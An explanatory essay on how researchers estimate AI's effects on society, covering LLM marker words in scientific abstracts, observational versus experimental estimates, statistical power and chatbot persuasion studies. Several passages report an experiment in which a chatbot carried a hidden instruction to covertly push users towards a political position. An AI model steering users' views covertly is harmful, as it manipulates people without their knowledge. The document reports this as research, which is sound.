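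Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated recommender with 2,000 users and four topics. Simulated users rated an item one point higher if one of their last three recommendations had been on the same topic, so their memory was longer than the method assumes. The researchers analysed one user's ratings and estimated the average rating after a recommendation of one topic. The reported estimates were 4.68 and 4.74, close to the true value of about 4.76. Adjusting for all three steps gave no estimate, because some of the necessary combinations never occurred in 751 rounds. A simple assumption can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that requires too much data, even if the simple one is wrong. The researchers also applied the model to avocado prices and sales in two American regions, where the true answer is unknown. Neither test involved a real platform.

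Feedback can also make margins of error much too narrow. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that companies retrain on data the models helped to create. A chance error in one model changes the data for the next, and a margin of error based only on the latest round leaves this out. The results concern the models' own settings, but estimates of effects across several retrainings probably have a similar problem.

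A platform could avoid most of these assumptions by randomising a small share of its recommendations.

### A pattern that only one cause would leave

Climate scientists have only one Earth, and no second one without greenhouse gases to compare it with. They can still attribute warming to those gases because different causes warm the planet in different patterns. Klaus Hasselmann developed the standard method, optimal fingerprinting, which writes the observed changes as a sum of patterns:

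observed changes = β₁ · pattern₁ + β₂ · pattern₂ + … + natural variability

Climate simulations supply a pattern for each possible cause, and a regression estimates the β for each pattern. The method is "optimal" because it gives more weight to the parts of a pattern where the climate naturally varies little. A β clearly above zero means scientists have detected the pattern, and a β near one means its size matches the simulation.

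As a simplified example, suppose greenhouse gases would warm the lower atmosphere by 1 degree and cool the stratosphere, the layer above it, by 1 degree, while a brighter sun would warm both by 1 degree. Ground-level temperatures alone could not separate the two causes, because both produce warming there. But if the lower atmosphere warmed by 0.9 degrees and the stratosphere cooled by 0.7, the only combination that fits is 0.8 times the greenhouse pattern plus 0.1 times the solar one.

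Climate scientists use physics to predict what patterns human emissions should produce, and simulations without those emissions to estimate how much the climate varies naturally. Nobody has a simulation of society that could predict the patterns AI should produce or estimate how much society would vary without it. However, language models do leave a recognisable pattern in writing.

### Excess words in scientific abstracts

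Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. Their expected share for 2024 extends the change between the two previous years without widespread chatbot use:

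expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

The researchers assumed that a declining word would stay at its 2022 level rather than keep falling, which keeps the estimated excess small. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

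The researchers then counted abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words. The share was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the difference was 13.4 points. The researchers conclude that language models helped write at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. This figure is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

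This calculation still uses a date, since its baseline ends in 2022, and by itself it would be an interrupted time series with a very short history. The signature adds evidence about the cause. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words were unusually common, and nearly all were about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, and nearly all were stylistic. New research topics don't explain words like "underscores", just as they didn't explain "meticulous" in the podcasts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that papers at a human–computer interaction conference had been getting longer and using less passive voice for decades, while their word choice had stayed fairly stable until language models arrived.

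Kobak and colleagues chose their words because those words had become more common, whereas climate scientists predict their patterns independently of the observations. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, provided independent evidence for Korean by having five language models write 1,437 abstracts. Of 27 expressions that had become more common in real abstracts, the models used 24 at similar or higher rates. Lee's false-date tests on the years before ChatGPT produced an excess of at most 2.9 percentage points, compared with 33.0 in 2026. Restricting the list to words that three language models all classed as style reduced the 2026 excess to 14.7 points, so changes in what Korean researchers study may explain part of the rise.

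### How many papers?

Kobak and two colleagues have since tried to estimate the full share of papers rather than a minimum. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), they start from the fact that an abstract that would have contained a word anyway can't reveal whether a model edited it. If p is the observed share and q the expected one, then

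share with AI assistance ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The formula divides this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, which gives a minimum AI-assisted share of 25%. With a large enough set of words, almost every assisted paper should contain at least one, and the minimum approaches the true share. The researchers estimate this way that 89% of biomedical papers from that month showed signs of AI assistance somewhere in the main text.

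The expected share is again a counterfactual, and it gets harder to defend each year. Saad and Ting (2026) show the problem in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* by extending the earlier trend under three different assumptions. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI assistance. Random error could move this estimate by about 8 points in either direction, while the choice of assumption could raise it by 26. A sample larger than their 207,111 papers would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of assumption.

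### Use is easier to see than consequences

The signature in these studies is in the prose, whereas in climate science it is in the temperature, which is the outcome people care about. A paper full of "delves" may report exactly the experiments its authors would have run without a chatbot. Saad and Ting found 513 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, and almost all of those authors said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing. A scientist could also ask a chatbot which hypothesis to test and then write up the results by hand. That chatbot would have had far more influence on the science than one used only for editing, but it would have left no trace in the vocabulary.

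A signature word doesn't prove that the writer used a model. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish AI-edited text from the writing of people who have picked up the vocabulary, as some podcast speakers apparently have. They expect the effect of people picking up the vocabulary to be much smaller and slower than that of AI editing.

Language is an exception, because the signature of AI use is itself an effect on language. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the marker words used to be much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were nearly as common in the first group as in the second, so scientific English has become more uniform.

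To find a signature in opinions or decisions, researchers would need to know beforehand which ones a system tends to produce, as they do with words. They could then check whether people moved most on the issues where the system leaned most. But a model learns many of its leanings from human writing, so it may lean in the direction opinion was already going.

### How the signature fades

In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified words such as "delve" and "intricate" as signs of ChatGPT. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that these words began to decline in scientific abstracts almost at once, while "significant", a less conspicuous word that ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising. The paper attributes the decline to the words' notoriety rather than to newer models. Notoriety was also the likelier explanation for "delve" in podcasts. Newer models have since dropped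 these words too, and *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that different models now overuse different words.

A falling count of marker words therefore may not mean that people are using chatbots less. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 markers in 221,425 summaries of research projects funded by British and American agencies. After ChatGPT's release, the markers' average rate rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 27% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). By 2026 the rate had fallen well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but was still rising at the NIH. Naser's data can't show whether applicants to the NSF and UKRI stopped using chatbots, switched to newer models or learned which words to delete.

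Updating the list of words helps, but searching for words whose use has recently risen carries the same risk as searching a series for a break. Lee reduced this risk by choosing the words from one half of the journals and measuring their use in the other half.

Saad and Ting used the papers that disclosed AI use to measure how strong the signature still was. If marker words become rarer even in papers known to be AI-assisted, the signature has faded, and a fall in marker words elsewhere need not mean that fewer people are using AI. They found that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, while the estimated share of assisted papers remained high. This correction depends on 392 papers in their main sample, and only 0.81% of astronomy papers in 2025 disclosed any AI use. Anyone applying it to emails, speeches or political posts would have trouble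 finding even that many authors who disclose a chatbot's help.

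## How close do observational estimates come to randomised experiments?

Nobody knows the true effect of ChatGPT on hiring or of X's algorithm on elections, so nobody can check the studies of them against the right answer. But researchers can try the same methods on a question that a randomised experiment has already answered, which is called a within-study comparison. They keep the experiment's treated group, set aside its randomly chosen control group, and find another comparison group of the kind an observational study would have had to use. Then they apply the observational method and see how far its result is from the experimental one:

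observational estimate − experimental estimate = bias + chance error in both estimates

The economist Robert LaLonde made the approach famous in 1986 with a study of an American job-training programme for disadvantaged workers. A randomised experiment showed that training raised men's earnings by roughly $900 a year. When LaLonde replaced the control group with men from a national household survey, the trainees appeared to earn over $15,000 less than they would have without training, because most men in the survey had better jobs to begin with. Statistical adjustments helped, but the estimate still depended heavily on the comparison group and the model.

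### 663 advertising experiments

A modern platform has far more information about each user than LaLonde had about each worker. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether that information is enough to bring observational estimates close to experimental results. It used 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020, with about 7.9 billion user records.

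In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. In the typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad at least once. Who saw it depended partly on Facebook's algorithm, which ran an auction each time there was space for an ad. An ad's chance of winning depended partly on the algorithm's estimate of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted, such as buy a pair of shoes.

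The researchers used the control group to calculate the ad's true effect on the people who saw it. Then they ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, activity on Facebook, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to act on the ad.

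They adjusted the comparison in two ways. Matching sorts users into 100 groups by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compares people within each group. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the number of people who took an action.

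| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose 105 of every 10,000 people who saw an ad bought the product. With a lift of 5%, 100 of them would have bought it anyway, and the ad caused the other 5 purchases. With a lift of 24%, we would credit the ad with about 20.

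The article that Gordon and colleagues published in 2023 reports the same medians. (A summary on the Kellogg School's page for the article has 28%, 19% and 6% for the experiments, apparently from an earlier draft. MSI's *The Ladder of Incrementality* (2022), a set of slides about the study, gives much higher medians for double machine learning: 143%, 126% and 68%. Those figures are exactly what one gets by adding the draft's median error to its median lift, which is a different quantity from the median estimate.)

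Each experiment measured several actions, giving 1,673 comparisons. Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 75% of them. The typical error was 115 percentage points for early actions, 103 for middle ones and 57 for late ones. These errors are larger than the gaps between the medians because some estimates were too high and others too low.

Double machine learning also found effects where there were hardly any. In the tenth of comparisons with the lowest experimental lifts, the median effect was slightly below zero in the experiments, but the method's median estimates were 23% for early actions, 41% for middle ones and 12% for late ones. Chance will have lowered some of those experimental results, but most of the experiments were too precise for chance to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

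### Why 5,000 features were not enough

Two women might look identical in Facebook's records on the Sunday before a campaign begins. On Tuesday, one of them looks at running shoes, and the shop's tracking code reports this to Facebook. The algorithm raises its estimate of how likely she is to buy, so the shoe ad wins an auction that evening and she sees it. On Wednesday, she buys the shoes she had already decided on. The other woman never sees the ad and buys nothing. An analyst who compared the two using only Sunday's records would wrongly credit the ad with the sale.

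Most of the 5,000 features were recorded on that Sunday. The researchers also had Facebook's more recent estimate of how likely a user was to act, but only from the first time the ad was considered for that user, and the typical campaign lasted 30 days. Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". To correct for the algorithm's selection, an analyst would need the information the algorithm had at each auction, including which other advertisers were bidding. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, and platforms rarely keep all of this information.

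A study by Tunuguntla (2021) supports this diagnosis. Tunuguntla built a system for bidding on ads and so had a record of every bid. An observational estimate using those records came close to the experimental one.

The errors were smaller, though still large, when advertisers were seeking new customers rather than people who had already visited their site, and when few people would have bought without the ad. After summarising an earlier study of 15 hand-picked experiments, Zettelmeyer (2024) described this study's results as "equally depressing".

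Adjusting for detailed data can remove most of the bias when the records capture why people were exposed. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) used a Facebook experiment to measure how much seeing a friend share a link makes people share it themselves. A simple observational comparison overstated the effect by 320%, but adjusting for more than 3,700 measures of each person's past behaviour removed over 97% of the bias. Friends tend to have similar and fairly stable tastes, which past behaviour reveals. The reasons for exposure are harder to reconstruct when an algorithm reacts to what someone did an hour ago.

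Many AI systems resemble the advertising case. A recommender picks content using its latest prediction of what a person will do, and a chatbot's answer depends on what the person has just typed. Cheng and colleagues assume that the researcher has data on every common cause of recommendations and viewing, which was not true of Facebook's own logs. People's reasons for choosing an AI, like the online sellers' plans, may not be in any platform's records. Data on past behaviour may also help less with chatbots than with shared links, because there are no records of chatbot use from before chatbots existed.

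The advertising study does not test designs that follow the same units over time. These designs can cancel out permanent differences between them, recorded or not, and are tested in separate within-study comparisons.

### One series on its own

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, published by Katherine Baicker and Svoronos in 2019, used this lottery to test the single interrupted time series, which has no comparison group. A researcher using only the lottery winners' records would have found a large, statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. The test is one of two within-study comparisons of the design in Svoronos's *Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time*.

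Suppose that after the lottery, the winners make 10 fewer visits a month than their earlier trend predicts, and the losers make 15 fewer. Since the lottery made the groups alike, the winners would also have fallen 15 below their trend without insurance, so insurance added 5 visits. An interrupted time series using only the winners would instead show a loss of 10. Visits might well fall in both groups because people sign up for insurance during a bad spell of health and then recover, just as a shop owner might try an AI tool after a bad month.

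This result is a reason for caution about any estimate that relies on extending one trend, such as the estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. It doesn't show that such estimates are usually wrong. The Italian smoking ban began on a date that had nothing to do with anyone's health that week, whereas people chose when to enter Oregon's lottery. An AI's release date is more like the date of the smoking ban, but each person or firm chooses when to adopt the AI, which is more like entering the lottery.

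Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, in *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, used the same lottery for a looser check. They found no significant effect of Medicaid on criminal charges or convictions, and their margin of error excludes most of the reductions in crime that earlier observational studies had estimated. Those studies covered other people and places, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in Medicaid's effect, a possibility that a within-study comparison removes.

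### Adding a comparison group

The results are much better for the comparative interrupted time series. This design measures how far the treated group departs from its earlier trend, then subtracts how far a comparison group departs from its own. Coopersmith and colleagues combined 12 tests of the design in *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*. Ten used a randomised experiment as the benchmark, and two used another design that researchers consider nearly as reliable. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the estimates fell within 0.10 standard deviations of the benchmark.

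In *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook examined when observational estimates come close to experimental results, using three school programmes, two in Indiana and one in Florida. In two of them, test scores had followed stable trends before the programme began, and the observational estimates came within 0.07 standard deviations of the experimental ones. In the third, scores had changed direction more than once beforehand, and the errors were much larger. When trends were volatile, the estimates were most accurate if the comparison schools had both similar earlier scores and similar pupils.

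Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, added four tests from England. For each programme, they compared the treated schools with other schools in the same regions, using national maths exam results from the four years before the programme and one year after. They used ordinary difference-in-differences where the earlier trends looked parallel, and fitted curves where the trends curved and diverged. The effects are in standard deviations of school averages, which makes them two or three times larger here than they would be in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

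| Programme | Earlier trends | Experiment | Observational estimate | Experiment minus observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic feedback in class | Parallel | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Helping teachers use research | Parallel | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Teachers observing each other | Curved and diverging | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Studying new maths at home first | Curved and diverging | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

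The average difference is only 0.03, and the parallel cases did best. But none of the four experiments found a statistically significant effect, and the last one had a standard error of 0.55. Two estimates that imprecise could easily have been half a standard deviation apart even if the method had no bias, so their closeness is partly luck. When Sims and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise comparisons, the average bias was 0.11, with a standard error of up to 0.10. This is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias of 0.2 or more, which is as large as most of the effects in the table. The 12 combined tests are stronger evidence that the design works.

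An observational estimate can also match the experimental average only because its errors cancel. If a method overstates the effect on young people by 5 points and understates it by 5 points on an equal number of older people, its overall estimate will agree with the experiment. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes newer work that compares observational and experimental estimates within subgroups for this reason, and other work on the limits of what an experiment can validate.

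Researchers seem to have tested synthetic controls against experiments less often. Placebo studies are a partial substitute, since the true effect is known to be zero. The synthetic Virginia failed one of these studies because it predicted cigarette sales badly after matching them closely for years.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Schools are an unusually favourable setting for observational estimates. Every pupil takes the same exam, the government keeps the results for years, and a programme in a few dozen schools barely affects the thousands of other schools. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* points out that reviews of within-study comparisons have mostly covered job training and education. Their results may therefore not apply to a chatbot with a billion users.

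The closest match among the AI studies is the study of the medical-device company that lowered its quota of queries. The company's branches did the same kind of work, it kept the same records on all of them, and the researchers found no clear divergence between them before the change. The school results are a reason to trust that study more, but they offer much less support for comparisons between occupations. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had already risen and fallen relative to other jobs before ChatGPT appeared, and this kind of unstable trend led to large errors in the estimates for the third American school programme.

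The length of the forecast also matters. Sims and colleagues forecast only one year ahead, and they cite research by Hallberg and colleagues that found more bias in longer forecasts. By mid-2026, studies that start from ChatGPT's release were forecasting more than three and a half years ahead.

A more basic limit is that a within-study comparison needs an experiment. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where an experiment is impossible, which is where people most need observational methods. Nobody can randomly assign countries to a world without ChatGPT, so nobody can measure the bias of a study that tries to estimate what that world would be like. Smaller tests are possible. For example, a company could randomly choose which offices get an AI tool first, then check whether difference-in-differences with offices outside the experiment gives the same estimate as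 the experiment.

### When the bias is larger than the effect

A bias of 0.05 standard deviations hardly matters if the effect is 0.5, but the effects of AI can be much smaller. In experiments, Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction shifted political views by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, and two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10. Effects that small would fall within the range of error that the comparative interrupted time series showed in the 12 tests, even though that method performed well for observational research.

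More data would not fix this. Suppose the true effect is 0.03 and the bias is 0.05, so that the estimate tends towards 0.08. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so the interval includes the true effect. With 100,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.009, and the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.09, which excludes the true effect. In the advertising study, the errors tended to be somewhat smaller in experiments with more users, but they remained large even though the typical experiment had more than 7 million.

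Combining many studies reduces bias only if their biases point in different directions. In the advertising data they mostly pointed the same way, because the algorithm showed ads to people who were already likely to buy. Studies of chatbots could share a bias too. If lonely people are more likely to start using chatbots, fifty surveys comparing users with non-users will all tend to exaggerate how much chatbots increase loneliness.

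A researcher could subtract a known bias, but only if it were roughly the same from one case to the next. In one group of comparisons from Gordon and colleagues, ads raised purchases and other late actions by about 4% according to the experiments, but a quarter of the estimates from double machine learning were above 41% and another quarter were below −62%.

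## How small an effect could these methods detect?

Even an unbiased study will probably miss an effect that is small compared with the random variation in its data. A study's power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when the true effect has a given size. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which its power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

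Both depend on the standard error. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push half of all estimates below that line, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% of estimates to clear the line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

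### A year of opinion polls

Suppose a monthly poll measures support for some policy, and random variation typically moves each month's figure 1.5 points away from its long-run level. A researcher compares average support in the 12 months after a chatbot's release with average support in the 12 months before. If the months are independent, the standard error is 1.5 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.61 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 1.7 points.

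Opinion in one month usually resembles opinion in the month before. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, the usual approximation for long series doubles the standard error to 1.22 points and the minimum detectable effect to 3.4 points. For a series this short, the exact increase is about 75%, to 1.07 and 3.0 points. The increase is smaller partly because opinion just before the release also resembles opinion just after it, so some of the noise cancels out.

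These figures assume that support was level before the release. If the researcher instead fits a straight line to the earlier year and extends it, any error in the slope throws the forecast off by more each month. The minimum detectable effect, averaged over the year, then rises from 1.7 points to more than 4.5, even if the months are independent.

### Dilution

A poll of the whole public includes people the AI never reached, and they dilute its effect. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who prioritized Republican issues by 4.7 points. If a chatbot moved its users that much and reached 20% of the public, overall support would shift by 0.2 × 4.7, or 0.94 points. The researcher with the monthly poll would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting this shift if the months were independent, and about one in seven with the autocorrelation.

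If months were independent, reaching 80% power would take about 40 months of polls on each side of the release. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, it would take about 13 years on each side, and the chatbot's effect would have to stay constant while nothing else changed the trend.

When an AI reaches only part of the public, its average effect on the public is diluted, and the amount of data needed to detect that effect rises with the square of the dilution. If the AI reaches a fifth of the public, a study needs 25 times as much data as it would if the AI reached everybody, assuming the same effect on each person reached. Following only the AI's users avoids this, but it brings back the confounders that affect who chooses to use the AI.

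Dilution can affect experiments too. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instruction to hear about basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but basic income still never came up in conversation for 40% of the group with the hidden instruction.

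The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 for the people who heard the argument because of the instruction. This assumes that the instruction affected people only through conversations in which they heard the argument. Dilution therefore explains a factor of two in the gap between the open and hidden versions, but the openly persuasive conversation was still about five times as effective as hearing the hidden arguments. One likely reason is that the hidden version was brief. The sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

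An opinion poll would have shown an even smaller effect, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. It moved opponents towards the policy by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. There were more supporters than opponents, so these shifts almost cancel, and average support would have risen by only about 0.006 standard deviations.

### Millions of people may not be enough

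Even a technology company's data can leave an effect imprecisely measured. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyses 25 randomised experiments on online advertising, most of which reached millions of people. It estimates each campaign's return, meaning its profit as a percentage of its cost. The median 95% confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 10% could have lost 40% of its cost or gained 60%.

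The returns to advertising are hard to measure because people's spending varies enormously while an ad costs very little, so even a profitable ad has only a tiny effect on the average person. The working-paper version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), describes a representative campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, a 25% return requires the ad to raise average spending by 35 cents. Average spending is $7 with a standard deviation of $75, so the researcher must detect an effect of 0.0047 standard deviations.

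With two million people split evenly between seeing the ad and not seeing it, a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, would detect this effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Showing that an ad had an effect is much easier than showing that it was worth the money. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return.

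Random assignment at least protected these experiments from bias. In the representative campaign, a 25% return corresponds to a 5% rise in sales. If an observational study compared people who saw the ad with people who didn't, and those who saw it would have spent 5% more even without it, the estimated effect would be double the true one.

Opinions vary less erratically than purchases, so studies of persuasion don't usually need millions of people. But detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with 80% power in a simple comparison would still take about 13,500 people in each group. Velez and colleagues came fairly close to that sensitivity with 2,566 people in total because they had asked the same people about basic income several times before the treatment began. Adjusting for those earlier answers and other characteristics seems to have roughly halved the standard error. Without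 the adjustment, the same reduction would have taken about four times as many participants. Observational records rarely include several earlier answers from the same people to the relevant question.

### More units, more periods and varied timing

Schochet (2021), in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, derived formulas for the precision of designs that follow groups of people, such as schools or regions, over time. For difference-in-differences with one start date and no autocorrelation, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

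(1/M_T + 1/M_C) × (1/A + 1/B) × (σ_u² + σ_p²/N)

M_T and M_C are the numbers of treated and comparison units, and A and B are the numbers of periods after and before the treatment. N is the number of people measured in each unit in each period. σ_p² is the variation between individuals, and σ_u² is the variation shared by everyone in a unit, for example because a factory closes in one region.

Adding people to each unit reduces only the last term. For this purpose, records of 300 million Americans divided into 50 states are mostly 50 observations per period. In one of Schochet's examples, a study needs 103 units with 50 people in each, or 75 units with 1,000 people in each.

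Adding units helps more, although halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many. Adding periods also helps, but less when outcomes are autocorrelated, because each month's outcome partly repeats the previous month's. Varied start dates make it less likely that a single outside event explains the whole result, but they reduce precision, especially if some units start so early that they have few prior measurements. Across the designs Schochet examined, varied timing and autocorrelation together roughly doubled the number of units needed on average.

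The choice of method can matter far more than the number of people. The table gives the total number of units Schochet found were needed to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, with 100 people per unit and two start dates.

| Method | 8 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 37 | 32 |
| Comparative interrupted time series, same slope before and after | 89 | 68 |
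| Comparative interrupted time series, separate slopes before and after | 297 | 641 |

The last row gets worse with more data because most of the added periods come after the treatment, so the earlier trend has to be forecast further ahead and errors in its slope matter more. In another example with 12 periods, the method needs 74 units to measure the effect in the first period after treatment, 127 in the third and 250 in the fifth. An AI's effects are therefore harder to measure if they take years to appear.

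Comparative interrupted time series had little bias in the tests against randomised experiments. It allows each group its own trend, which protects a study from a confounder that was already making the groups diverge. But the table shows that this can require eight times as many units as assuming parallel trends to detect the same effect. A researcher with data on 40 regions may have to choose between a precise estimate that depends on a doubtful assumption and an estimate too imprecise to be useful.

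### Fifty states

The newer methods for staggered rollouts have a similar drawback, because they discard comparisons with people who already have the AI and so have less data to work with. Hollenbach and Egerod (2024), in *How many is enough?*, added artificial effects to real data on US states and checked how often these methods detected them. The effects had to be as large as 10% to 15% for the methods to have 80% power.

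If states allowed an AI tutor into their schools at different dates, and it raised some outcome by 5%, a researcher comparing states would probably miss the effect. Hollenbach and Egerod suggest measuring outcomes by county even when whole states adopt a policy, which can improve statistical power in some conditions.

They also used data on publicly traded firms to see how many units a study needs. Even the most precise methods generally needed more than 250, depending on the outcome and the size of the effect. Chen and Stratton's study of AI coding tools had 718 firms. The medical-device company study had only 42 branches, but lowering the quota there cut queries by about a third, an effect large enough to detect in a small sample. With ten donors, a synthetic control's placebo p-value can't fall below 1/11, so no effect of any size would pass the 5% threshold.

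### When a weak study finds something

A significant result from a weak study is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too large, even though finding an effect despite the noise might seem especially impressive.

In the polling example with autocorrelation, the true shift was 0.94 points and the standard error was 1.07. An estimated rise has to be at least 2.1 points to be significant, so any significant rise will be more than double the true one. On average, it will be about 2.6 points, nearly three times the true shift. This happens even when the analysis is done correctly, because only large overestimates reach significance.

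In Hollenbach and Egerod's simulations of weak effects, statistically significant estimates were too large by several hundred percent on average, and about one in ten had the wrong sign. A state-level study of a weakly harmful AI could therefore report a large and significant benefit.

The medical-device company's sales result may be exaggerated. Sales rose by 7% with a standard error of 3 points, so the study had 80% power only for effects of about 8.4% or more. If the true effect were 3%, the estimate would have been significant only if it were about 6% or more.

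Exaggeration comes from paying attention to an estimate only when it is significant. Velez and colleagues publicly committed to their main comparison before they collected any outcome data, so there is less reason to think their estimate of 0.034 is inflated. It is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.069, and it passed the 5% threshold only in the one-sided test they registered. In seven weekly surveys during the treatment, which asked just one of the three questions, they found no significant effect. Most of the group hadn't heard the argument in the early weeks, so those results don't contradict a small effect at the end.

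If journals and newspapers favour significant results, the published record will make AI's effects look larger than they are. Readers would hear about the 2.6-point estimate but not about the six similar studies that found no significant effect.

### Searching many outcomes

An AI system might affect many outcomes, such as language, loneliness, voting, hiring and homework, so researchers have good reason to test many of them. But each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. When Kreitmeir and Raschky first studied Italy's ChatGPT ban, they found one significant effect among the 16 in their main table. If the ban had done nothing and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been 56%.

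The problem is worse when power is low. Suppose a researcher tests 100 outcomes, 10 of which an AI has changed, and, as in the polling example, has a one-in-seven chance of detecting each change. On average, the researcher would find 1.4 of the real changes and 4.5 false ones (5% of the other 90), so about three-quarters of the significant results would be wrong.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5% or less, but raises the minimum detectable effect in the polling example from 3.0 points to 4.1.

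Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Velez and colleagues used this method on participants' agreement with eight statements about the chatbot. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction agreed slightly more that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less that they would recommend it or keep using it. The p-values for these four results were each about 0.006 before adjustment and 0.049 after, just under the threshold.

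A researcher can also choose one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as suggestions for later studies. This doesn't reduce statistical power, but the researcher has to know which outcome the AI is likely to affect. Yakura and colleagues could rank words by how much ChatGPT favoured them before checking whether podcasters used them more. Nobody has a comparable ranking of the opinions or habits that an AI is most likely to change.

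### How large are the effects of chatbots?

Recent experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how large an effect a study of the public would have to detect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. The four leading models in the final experiment moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

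Effects on votes seem to be smaller. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot argued for one of the candidates. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so it isn't clear that people would respond the same way during a real campaign.

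Chatbots can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

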